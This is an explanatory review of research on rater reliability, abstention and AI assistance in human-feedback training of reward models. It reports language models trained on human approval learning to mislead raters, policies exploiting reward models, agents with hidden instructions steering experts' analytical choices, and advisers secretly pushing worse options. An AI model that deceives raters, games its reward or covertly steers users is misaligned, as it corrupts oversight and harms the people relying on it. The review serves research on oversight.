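Liu, Pan and colleagues found that replacing win/loss labels with exact probabilities raised accuracy on RewardBench from 76.7% to 81.9% for one model and from 82.4% to 87.0% for the other. Their probabilities came from a strong reward model and were correct by construction. Human estimates can be wrong, and someone who says 90% when 75% would be accurate teaches the reward model a reward gap of 2.20 instead of 1.10.

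Filtering out people instead of verdicts is also difficult, because it can change the majority verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters changed many majority verdicts on harm, and they tested the effect by repeatedly drawing panels of five. The panel majority differed from the whole crowd's on 17 prompts when all five raters came from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they came from the less consistent half.

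Ghafouri and colleagues measure inconsistency by dividing the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by the variance across random sets of that person's ratings. This catches people who answer haphazardly, but prompts within a theme differ in how harmful they are. A careful rater who separates mild requests from severe ones will have a higher variance than one who gives every prompt on the theme 100. A filter could therefore remove some of the most discerning people, and the verdicts it changes could get worse. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train reward models on the filtered data.

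No published experiment seems to directly test how abstaining for lack of expertise affects the reward model. Researchers could ask generalists and specialists to judge the same technical comparisons and to say, for each verdict, whether they would rather have abstained. They could then train a reward model with each treatment of the abstentions and test the models on comparisons that a separate group of experts had settled. For now, the case for dropping such abstentions rests on the arithmetic and on indirect evidence.

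### Where everybody abstains

If all the raters abstain on quantum field theory and the project drops those comparisons, the reward model still scores physics answers. It extrapolates from other subjects, where answers with neat equations and plenty of citations may usually have won. A language model trained against those scores is then rewarded for neat equations and citations whether or not the physics is right. Nobody has compared an elegant wrong derivation with a plain right one, so the reward model's loss has no term that would correct this.

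Stiennon and colleagues showed how far such training can go wrong. They trained summarisers against an early reward model to varying degrees and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, people liked them less even though the reward model predicted they would like them more, and eventually its scores ran opposite to people's preferences. The team traced the risk partly to training the reward model on few comparisons from a narrow range of summaries. Abstention didn't cause the failure, but when feedback providers abstain on a whole subject, they narrow that range further.

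Half votes help here by training the reward model to score both outputs equally, which discourages it from applying habits learned on other subjects. Chen and colleagues show that, in theory, ideal DPO training on a pair with a true preference of 50% leaves the relative likelihood of the two outputs unchanged. A project with no informed verdicts on a subject could therefore defend half votes as a way of leaving the model alone. It would have to remove them as soon as experts started to supply verdicts, for the reason given earlier.

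A better remedy is to have experts judge a random sample of the comparisons that raters skipped, and to give those verdicts extra weight. Suppose raters abstain on 800 out of 1,000 cardiology comparisons and the budget covers 80 expert verdicts. If the project picks those 80 at random and counts each one ten times, then on average the loss is the same as if experts had judged all 800. The estimate is noisier, and each expert mistake also counts ten times, but cardiology keeps its proper share of the training data. Sending experts only the easiest or most interesting comparisons would bias the estimate.

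Developers also have to collect new comparisons as the language model changes, because it will start to produce outputs unlike any that raters have seen. Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training and found that this stopped the system from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. This works only if the raters who see the new outputs can judge them, and generalists who abstained on the first batch of physics answers will presumably abstain on the next.

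Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different random samples of the data, then asked people to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. Such disagreement can reveal a subject with too little data. But they called this method a crude approximation, and it made the results worse on some tasks. Reward models trained on much the same data can also make the same bad extrapolation.

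The last defence is to limit how far training can move the language model. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward:

R = r − β log(probability under the trained model / probability under the original model)

They used β = 0.05 in their main runs. An output that has become 1,000 times as likely then gets a penalty of 0.05 × ln(1,000) ≈ 0.35, so a spurious reward advantage of 0.5 in a subject nobody labelled would still outweigh it. A larger β would prevent that, but it would also hold back improvement on subjects with good data. A project that records abstentions could instead predict how likely raters are to abstain on each prompt and raise β only where that chance is high. It can't do this if it has stored the abstentions as ties.

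### Models that learn to win approval

An abstention rate measured before training may fall during training. If training rewards outputs that raters approve of, the language model may become better at looking right, and raters may no longer have the doubts that would have led them to abstain. Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported an effect of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024).

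In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against a reward model based on either people's judgements of such arguments or general preferences from Chatbot Arena. In the other task, a model wrote short programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with about two simple tests. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program.

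| Task and reward | Change in raters' approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs became hardly any more correct, and raters became more confident in their mistakes. On the questions, they marked more wrong answers as right with 100% confidence, while on the programs the increase was mainly in mistakes made with 75% confidence. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

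Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), traced much of this to what they consider bugs. The reward models for the question task never received the passage, so they could reward a persuasive argument but couldn't check whether it was true. The language model received only the beginning of the passage, which in roughly 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. On the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off.

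Chandna and colleagues then reran the question task with the general reward. With the original code, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% when they used a newer language model, gave both models the full passage and added a prompt to reason before answering. When they kept the new model and prompts but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern did not return. Missing information therefore explains why the model failed to learn the task, but the older model or its prompts must also have contributed to the misleading behaviour. They did not rerun the other two settings or the human study, and they accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

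Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They argued that a reward model without the passage simulates people who have too little time to check a long article. They added that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that they had never prompted or trained the model to deceive. They still describe the behaviour as unintended, but grant that people can disagree about what counts as unintended.

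The disputed design is still informative about abstention, because its reward model scores arguments about a passage it hasn't seen, like a rater who is out of their depth and has no way to decline. Training against that reward model produced persuasion without accuracy. Training did produce accuracy when the reward model had the passage and the other changes were made.

The reanalysis weakens the claim that ordinary training leads to this result, but it doesn't change the human judgements. Experienced readers who had the passage and were paid more for correct verdicts accepted about two thirds of the trained models' wrong answers. Many of them felt certain, so they would have had no reason to abstain.

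## How to detect raters who are confident but cannot assess the output

An abstention button doesn't catch confident errors, and checking the finished reward model is unlikely to reveal them, so projects need to test the raters themselves. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reversed a random 10% of the verdicts in Anthropic's 2022 comparisons and trained a small reward model on the result. The model's accuracy on held-out comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

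### Why confident behaviour is not enough

Raters who decide quickly and rarely change their minds can seem like experts without being experts. Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, tried judging raters by how they work on an accounting platform where an AI model categorises each transaction and a bookkeeper confirms or corrects it. Their data cover six months and 541,621 review events from 483 reviewers, who confirmed the model's prediction 71% of the time.

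They gave each reviewer a separate behavioural score for each client whose books they worked on. Review time counted for 40% of the score, with full marks for taking between 30 seconds and five minutes. Rarely undoing one's own decisions and making long unbroken runs of confirmations or corrections counted for 30% each. To check the score, they looked at whether other reviewers later overturned the corrections. They then split the reviewers who rarely revised their own decisions into two groups.

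| | High survival | Low survival |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer-client pairs | 1,211 | 577 |
| Average behavioural score | 70.1 | 76.2 |
| Corrections that survived | 99.2% | 5.2% |

The worse group got the higher score. One likely reason is that inattentive reviewers can score well. A reviewer who clicked "confirm" on everything would get full marks for consistency and for never undoing a decision.

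The contrast between 99.2% and 5.2% is less dramatic than it looks, because Sinha and Pandey split the groups by survival rate, at 85%, which guaranteed some gap. The low-survival group must also have made very few corrections. About 98.4% of corrections across the platform survived, so other reviewers overturned roughly 2,500 out of 157,000. Even if all of those came from the low-survival group, it would have averaged fewer than five corrections per pair. The study required at least 20 reviews per pair, but most of those could be confirmations. The evidence is therefore good enough to reject the behavioural score but not to identify 577 cases of dangerous overconfidence. The reviewers also never stated their confidence, so "overconfident" is an inference from their behaviour.

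Experience made no visible difference to survival, which stayed between 98.5% and 99.4% from reviewers' first week with a client to beyond their sixteenth. Sinha and Pandey conclude that companies should select people with good judgement rather than wait for it to develop. But a rate that starts at 98.6% has almost no room to rise, and reviewers who make few corrections hardly affect the rate. Sinha and Pandey accept that deliberate feedback might still help.

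They also built a router, a separate program that estimated the chance that a reviewer would confirm the AI's prediction. It based this estimate, which they call the model's self-knowledge, on the AI's stated confidence and on past confirmation rates for the vendor, category and client. On clients the program had not seen, the estimate had an AUC of 0.845, against 0.662 for the AI's own confidence. Reviewers had corrected 92.5% of the transactions in the lowest-scoring 20%. The router would have approved the other 80% automatically, and these still contained 29.1% of all corrections, compared with 36.3% when the AI's own confidence was used to select them. These figures come from past records, not a live trial.

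Survival is also weak evidence that a correction is right. A wrong correction may survive because nobody looked again or because the next reviewer shared the mistake, and a less informed colleague may overturn a specialist's correct change. Survival does not detect reviewers who wrongly confirm the AI's errors. Sinha and Pandey acknowledge that survival depends on the quality of the whole pool of reviewers and would prefer an external check. Both work for Docyt, the company behind the platform, and outsiders cannot examine the records.

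### Gold items from the rater's own subject

A project that uses gold items to set bonuses can also use them to find errors that raters made with confidence. For this to work, raters have to give a confidence rating with each verdict, and the gold items have to come from their subject and be about as hard as their real work.

Easy items only show that a rater is paying attention. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) mixed in responses to a different prompt. Crowd workers gave the misplaced response a lower rating more than 97% of the time, but workers recruited in the same way missed many factual errors.

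Even hard gold items measure an individual rater imprecisely. Suppose good raters make a confident error on 10% of them and poor raters on 30%. If everyone judges 20 items and the project flags anyone with four or more confident errors, it will flag 89% of the poor raters and 13% of the good ones. In a workforce of 90 good raters and 10 poor ones, that is about 9 poor raters and 12 good ones. A flag should therefore lead to more checks rather than dismissal.

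Gold items tend to be questions that experts could settle. A rater may do well on those and still be unable to assess disputed or unusual ones.

### Planted flaws

Project staff can make test items by taking a sound answer and changing one important detail, such as a drug dose, the sign of a term in an equation or a court's ruling. They keep the tone and length the same and ask raters to compare the two versions. Because the staff made the change, they know which version is better and where the flaw is.

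In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did something similar with whole answers. They had a language model complete 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality by telling it to be excellent, good or intermediate on six criteria, including precision, completeness and depth of analysis. Practising lawyers, who could skip tasks outside their expertise, made 1,530 comparisons and chose the answer that was meant to be better 66.9% of the time.

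That figure doesn't show that the lawyers were wrong a third of the time, because the instructions may not always have made the "excellent" answer better than the "good" one. An AI judge preferred the "excellent" answer in only 69 of 100 comparisons. Planting a single flaw makes a clearer test, since there is less doubt about which version is worse.

Tests that use planted flaws can overstate how well raters assess real output. If an edit leaves an awkward sentence, raters can spot it without knowing the subject. Once they know that some answers contain planted mistakes, they may also read more carefully than usual. Models trained to win approval, like those in Wen and colleagues' experiments, can make mistakes that are harder to see than any a tester would think to plant.

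### Asking for the decisive error

Someone who understands an answer should be able to say what is wrong with it. The project can ask raters to mark the sentence that decided their verdict and correct it. An expert can check one marked sentence much faster than a whole answer.

A general request for reasons is much less useful, because people can give reasons for choices they never made. Wu asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI responses. In 4 of each person's 20 comparisons, Wu presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected and asked them to explain the choice. They noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. Their explanations for the swapped responses were no different in length or timing from those for their actual choices. One person praised a rejected answer about Lucifer and the morning star as specific and accurate, although it contained factual errors.

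The problem may be smaller than the experiment suggests. The explanation page didn't show the two responses side by side, and some people gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they may have remembered that choice but not objected to the swap. Swapping would also be a poor way to test individual raters, because 39 of the 50 missed all four swaps and the project would have to deceive its workers.

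Asking raters to name the decisive error works best on items with planted flaws, because the project can score the answers without an expert. A rater who guesses will choose the better version half the time but will rarely identify the planted flaw, such as an altered dose. On ordinary items, a rater may name a real but minor error and miss the serious one, or may confidently "correct" something that was right.

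### Changing only the surface

A project can test whether raters rely on tone or length by keeping the content of two answers, A and B, fixed and varying only their presentation. Raters might first compare a confident version of A with a cautious version of B, then some weeks later compare a cautious A with a confident B. If they prefer the confident version both times, they are probably not judging the content.

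Hosking and colleagues studied tone in 2023 by giving language models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. Crowd workers marked the errors in the responses, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves. The workers missed factual errors overall, with more missed in assertive responses and fewer in cautious ones. They marked more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. Cautious responses also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so tone was not the only difference. The researchers' own judgements, which served as the expert standard, may also have been biased.

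Yang and colleagues tested the effect of length, because the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of their original comparisons. They kept each "excellent" answer and had the model write a new version of the weaker one, which was now longer than the excellent answer by about as many words as the old version had been shorter. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of these new pairs, each matched to a pair they had judged before.

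| Comparison | Pairs | Chose "excellent" when it was longer | Chose "excellent" when it was shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for half the overall drop, or 13.3 points. That is about two thirds of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance, which leaves 7 points for everything else. Yang and colleagues don't treat all 13.3 points as bias, because a longer legal answer may contain more useful analysis and rewriting may have changed the answers' quality in other ways. Still, lawyers who were free to skip unfamiliar tasks gave verdicts that depended heavily on length or on something correlated with it.

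In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) describe a cleaner way to build such pairs. A language model rewrites an answer to add a feature such as jargon, then rewrites the new version to remove it. The test compares the two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both. They made 100 pairs for each of five features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness) and had three people judge each pair. On average, people slightly disfavoured these features (correlation −0.12), while a strong reward model favoured them (correlation 0.36). *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also found only a modest length bias in human preferences.

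Presentation therefore does not always mislead raters, and a project should measure how much it sways each of them, which takes many items. The twelve lawyers judged an average of 25 matched pairs each, which would give one lawyer's drop a margin of error of roughly 26 points, about as large as the average drop. A rater who guesses at random will also pass, because tone and length don't affect random guesses.

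### Repeated items

The simplest test, which doesn't require knowing the correct verdicts, is to show a rater the same comparison again after a few weeks with the two answers swapped. Suppose a rater says they are 95% sure of each of 100 verdicts, then repeats the comparisons with the same confidence and reverses 30 verdicts. If each comparison has one correct verdict, each reversal means the rater was wrong once. At least 30 of the 200 verdicts, or 15%, were therefore wrong, while the rater's stated confidence implies 5%, so the rater is overconfident.

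Repeating a comparison can't reveal mistakes that a rater makes every time. Someone who always prefers the longer answer will be perfectly consistent, and so will many experts. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise* (Fiechter and Kornell, 2021), people estimated how many asterisks they had seen on a screen. Those who had practised with feedback were much more accurate, and their repeated estimates of the same display varied so little that averaging them no longer helped. A good rater should be consistent, but consistency isn't enough to identify one. Swapping the tone or length of the two answers before repeating the comparison makes the test harder to pass with a simple habit.

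Raters may also remember their earlier verdict, or change it because they have learned something. On a matter of taste, a reversal shows only that the preference was weak.

### Expert re-rating

All of these tests use special items. To find out how often confident verdicts are wrong in ordinary work, a project has to draw a random sample of the comparisons raters did not escalate and send them to experts who can't see the original verdicts. If experts disagree with 30 out of 200 verdicts, the disagreement rate is 15%, plus or minus about 5 points. The project can then break the results down by subject and stated confidence, and have experts check more verdicts where the rate looks high.

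The rate of disagreement isn't quite the raters' error rate, because experts make mistakes too. If raters are wrong on 10% of comparisons and experts independently on 5%, they will disagree on

0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14%

In this case the check makes raters look worse than they are. If the experts fall for the same polished mistakes as the raters, the check makes the raters look better than they are, and a larger sample will not correct that.

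Experts also need a precise question. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,168 comparisons in which clinicians chose the better of two AI answers and also scored both on separate criteria. In 39% of cases the clinician scored the chosen answer no higher for accuracy than the rejected one, and in 46% no higher for harmlessness. Length, clarity and completeness predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. Many of these choices were reasonable, since clarity is a good reason to choose between two equally safe answers, and clinicians picked the answer they scored as less accurate only 2% of the time. But a project that wants to know whether a rater missed a dangerous mistake should ask the expert that, rather than which answer is better overall.

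Checking every rater this way would cost too much. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) proposes sorting raters into groups that agree with one another, then checking a few random items from each large group and keeping the group that does best. If reliable raters make up at least a quarter of the crowd, there can be at most four separate groups of that size, so the expert has little to check. The procedure assumes that reliable raters mostly agree, but not that the largest group is right.

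### The "surprisingly popular" method

Raters who spot a mistake that most people miss often know they are in the minority. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use this knowledge to find the right answer when the majority is wrong. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that gets more votes than predicted.

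Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large, famous city, and they expect others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect most others to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predicted on average, so the method picks it.

Suppose that 70% of raters prefer a polished medical answer, A, and the other 30% prefer B because they have spotted a wrong dose in A. A's supporters predict that 85% of raters will choose A, and B's supporters predict 70%. The average prediction is

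0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 70% = 80.5%

A gets only 70%, less than predicted, so B is surprisingly popular. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) explains that the two groups' predictions differ because people treat their own answer as a sample of what others think.

Weighting votes by confidence can't replace Prelec and colleagues' method. They construct two questions with identical votes and confidence but opposite right answers, so any formula that uses only votes and confidence must get one wrong. On 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, their method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It also did better than the alternatives on the skin lesions, which were judged by professional dermatologists.

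Later results were weaker. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports three preregistered studies of sports and election forecasts.

| Forecasts and forecasters | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|
| Football, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Football, students with top scores on a knowledge test | 59.0% | 60.2% |
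| Elections, everyone | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Elections, self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| Elections, people with top scores on a knowledge test | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Basketball, mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The method helped a little among people whose test results or recruitment suggested real knowledge, and did worst among people who merely called themselves experts. This is a reason to test raters' knowledge before relying on their predictions, although forecasting differs from judging a finished answer.

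The method fails if nobody has spotted the mistake, or if those who spotted it think it is obvious. In the medical example, if B's supporters expected only 30% of raters to choose A, the average prediction would be 68.5% and the wrong answer would win. The method also needs several raters for each comparison, while many projects pay for only one. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the method to rankings of four alternatives, which could suit projects that ask raters to order several outputs. A sensible use would be to send a comparison to an expert whenever the popular and surprisingly popular answers differ.

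### When no expert can check

Some outputs are too difficult for any available rater to assess, such as a long argument in a field with no established answers. Agreement among raters is weak evidence that they are right about such an output, because its confident tone may have persuaded them all, or they may have consulted the same AI model.

Disagreement between raters can reveal overconfidence. If two raters who both claim to be 95% sure give opposite verdicts on 40% of comparisons, one of them is wrong each time, so their average accuracy can't exceed 80%.

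| Test | What it can do without an expert |
|---|---|
| Repeated items, with or without changes to tone or length | Show that a rater contradicts themselves |
| Planted flaws | Show that a rater misses damage, since breaking a step in an argument almost always makes it worse |
| Naming the decisive error | Help if anyone can check the error, such as a slip in arithmetic or an invented reference |
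| Gold items | Measure skill on related questions with settled answers, which may not carry over |
| Surprisingly popular answers | Help only if some raters understand the question and expect to be outnumbered |
| Expert re-rating | Nothing |

These tests can reveal that a rater is unreliable, but passing them doesn't show that the rater's judgments are right. A rater who catches every planted error may still miss a false assumption that the whole argument depends on.

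Peer prediction tries to go further by rewarding answers that help to predict other people's answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. A predictor, which can be a much weaker model, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after seeing another's. The second participant's score is

score = log(probability after) − log(probability before)

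The score is 0.47 if seeing an answer raises the probability from 50% to 80%, and −0.92 if it lowers the probability from 50% to 20%. Qiu and colleagues prove that when everyone starts from the same background beliefs, no participant can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. When beliefs differ, this is still approximately true if the pool is large and varied enough. In their experiments, when the models were much larger than the AI judge, the method distinguished honest models from deceptive ones better than the judge did.

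They did not test it on human raters, and it guards against dishonesty more than ignorance. Raters who all fall for the same polished mistake can report honestly, and each one's error will help predict the others'. If nobody can establish the right answer, a project should record the comparison as unresolved, however confident its raters are.

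## What AI assistance does to raters' accuracy and confidence

With help from an AI model, a rater may be able to judge a comparison that they couldn't judge alone. Suppose a history teacher has to compare two answers about a painkiller, one of which recommends a dangerous dose. If the AI finds the passage in a prescribing guide that gives the maximum daily dose, the teacher can check both answers against it and reach a sound verdict. If the AI only gives its own verdict and a justification in fluent medical language, the teacher may feel just as sure without being able to check whether the verdict is right.

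A study has to measure accuracy and confidence separately to tell these cases apart. A project can end up worse off even when both rise. Suppose a rater is right 60% of the time and reports 65% confidence, and AI help raises these figures to 70% and 85%. With the costs from the earlier escalation example, the cut-off for answering is 75%. Without help, the rater's confidence is below the cut-off, so they escalate, at an expected cost of 2.5 per comparison. With help, their confidence is above it, so they answer, but their 70% accuracy is still below it, and the expected cost rises to 3.

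### Higher scores without better self-knowledge

Fernandes and colleagues tested both effects in *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), which Koch reviews. In two preregistered studies, 246 and 452 people worked on logical reasoning problems like those in the US law school admission test. In the first study, people who used a language model scored about 3 points above a baseline for normal performance. They also overestimated their scores by about 4 points, so the average participant seems to have believed they scored about 7 points above the baseline.

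People overestimate themselves without AI too, so the model may not have caused all of the 4-point error. But it raised people's scores without giving them an accurate idea of how well they had done. The Dunning-Kruger pattern flattened or disappeared, so a project can't assume that its strongest raters will remain the best judges of their own work once everyone has an assistant. However, people were estimating their total score, and someone can misjudge a total while still knowing which answers to doubt.

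AI assistance can greatly improve accuracy. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft agent that helps security analysts sort emails reported as possible scams. The agent improved analysts' verdict accuracy by 77% compared with a control group, and analysts using it found up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute. Some of the speed gain came from the agent putting the most likely threats at the top of the queue, which can help even if analysts judge each email no better. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent.

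Raters can misuse AI help by trusting it too little as well as too much. *A Better Way to Think About AI* (The Atlantic, 2025) describes an experiment in which radiologists gained nothing on average from AI predictions, even though the AI outperformed two thirds of them. They often overrode the AI when it was confident. People may do this partly because they overrate their own ability. Koch cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted.

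### Judging an AI that is usually right

Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In many of their experiments, an AI adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always agrees with this adviser is right 50% of the time, so almost any real checking looks like an improvement. Real assistants are usually right, so agreeing with them is a much better strategy and harder to beat.

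Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this more realistic case. They told participants that the AI was correct most of the time, but not always. In their first study, 192 people answered two-option questions that were meant to be hard without specialist knowledge. The AI, a version of GPT-4, was known to get 75% of such questions right. Participants gave a probability for each answer, talked freely with the AI, then gave their probabilities again. Half of them first had to read the AI's arguments for both answers.

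In the second study, participants checked long answers from the same model by searching online. One group also got the model's guidance on how to research its claims. Neither approach had an overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

This result is discouraging for projects that hope to solve the problem by giving raters more time and a search engine. A rater who already believes an answer may look for support and find it. If research raises raters' confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones, they are less likely to escalate the errors.

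Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment with more optimistic results, in which people who talked with a language model did better on difficult questions than either the people or the model alone. They think much of the improvement came from people who already knew some answers that the model didn't. For example, a person who knows the answers to 30% of a set of two-option questions and guesses the rest would get 65% right on average. Suppose an AI gets 75% right, with its mistakes spread evenly across the questions. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the AI on the rest, the pair gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 82.5% right, even though the person hasn't evaluated any of the AI's arguments.

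On the factual questions in that experiment, people who exchanged more than one message with the AI were less likely to answer correctly. This may be because they talked longer about harder questions, but the result is not evidence that questioning the AI further helped.

The copying strategy depends on people recognising what they know, which is the same skill they need to abstain. The strategy also becomes less useful as AI improves. If the AI in the example were right 95% of the time, the person's knowledge would add 1.5 points instead of 7.5. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues cite, found a similar pattern. When the AI was better than the people, people working with AI usually did worse than the AI alone, but when the people were better, they usually did better with AI than either did alone.

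### When confidence follows the AI's

People's confidence in their own judgement also tends to move towards the confidence that an AI expresses, as Li, Yang and colleagues found in *As confidence aligns* (2025), a randomised experiment that Koch reviews. People who had worked with a highly confident AI remained more confident after its help ended. Telling participants immediately whether they had been right reduced the AI's influence on their confidence but did not remove it.

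The novices who learned better calibration from an overcautious blood-cell AI may have benefited from the same tendency. Whether a person's calibration improves or worsens depends on how the AI's confidence compares with the level of confidence that the person's own accuracy justifies.

A rating project's abstention threshold can therefore go out of date. Suppose a rater's verdicts at 80% stated confidence are right 75% of the time on gold items, so the project sets the cut-off at 80%. The project then introduces a very confident assistant, and the rater's confidence rises by ten points on every item, including those they rate alone. Verdicts that the rater used to give at 70% confidence now pass the cut-off, though the rater's unaided judgement is no better. The project would need to retest the rater on both assisted and unassisted items after introducing the assistant.

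### Anthropic's trial with professional analysts

People usually assume that experts who delegate work to an AI agent keep the important decisions for themselves, as Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) notes. The trial behind that post, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom* by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested this assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had.

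Participants spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They had to estimate how much an advisory service had raised productivity on the farms of a fictional cooperative, then recommend either extending the service to every farm or ending it. According to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%.

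*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four decisions in the analysis for which either option was defensible. Analysts could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and could adjust for differences between farms or compare how farms changed over time. They could assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the service, and could weight farms by production or equally.

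A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each of these decisions and the final recommendation. Participants didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German trade press report, the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its side honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

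Participants chose the agent's side on 86% of the four analytical decisions, against 50% expected by chance. The researchers had registered four effects to test:

| What the agent's lean might change | Effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choices on the four analytical decisions | +72 points | below 0.001 |
| The final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicted with one's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
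| Abandoning a side one had already taken on an analytical decision | +53 points | below 0.001 |

The figures of 86% and 72 points describe the same result. If nobody reacted against the agent, 72% of choices would have followed whichever side the coin gave the agent, and 28% would have been the same either way. Half of that 28% would match the agent's side by chance, which brings the total matching the agent to 86% (72 + 14).

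Participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. Disagreement raised switching by 53 points, which implies a rate of about 7% when the agent agreed.

The middle two effects were not statistically significant, though a trial of 50 people could easily miss a moderate effect. The agent also influenced the recommendation indirectly. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips for the analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An analyst who lets the agent choose the measure, method, farms and weights may therefore be letting it largely determine the conclusion.

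Participants later remembered most of their decisions accurately. When asked to justify their decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. KIberblick also reports that nobody suspected the agent's position had been assigned, and that people who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

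### Why the trial matters for ratings

Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and the trial is no evidence that AI made the experts less accurate. An analyst with no strong view may sensibly let a good argument decide, and Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along. But the trial does show that a manager can learn very little about an expert's own judgement from their signature, and wouldn't be able to tell this from the expert's confidence or stated reasons.

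The agent seems to have helped on tasks with clearer standards. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. Median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. IT之家 doesn't say how many people worked without AI or how the researchers chose them, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the groups. But the gap is large enough to take seriously, and a project that banned AI help altogether might well get worse work.

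If many raters on a project use the same assistant, its recommendations can skew the reward model. Suppose 100 raters compare two outputs, and the assistant recommends A. If raters respond as the analysts did, 72 of them choose A because the assistant recommends it. The other 28 would make the same choice whatever it recommended. Suppose 20 of them choose B and 8 choose A. A then wins by 80 votes to 20, and the reward model learns a gap of 1.39 in favour of A. If those 28 are representative of how all 100 would have chosen unaided, the reward model should have learned a gap of 0.92 in favour of B.

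In the trial, coin flips kept the agents' preferences evenly divided, but ordinary assistants tend to favor the same options. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent with no assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. IT之家 reports the researchers' warning that teams using the same model could produce a false consensus.

The trial was limited to one task with synthetic data, and its agent was instructed to take a side, unlike most assistants. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Almost a third of the participants had at most two years' experience in analysis. All the participants knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, so people who knew more about farming might have resisted more. Their unfamiliarity with the subject makes the trial more relevant to raters, who often know how to judge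 an argument but not the field it comes from. IT之家 reports that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI all failed to reliably reduce the agent's influence.

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes another experiment, by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people made everyday financial or emotional decisions with an AI adviser. The researchers designed each decision to have one best option and three worse ones. Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option, and some of those also used established influence tactics.

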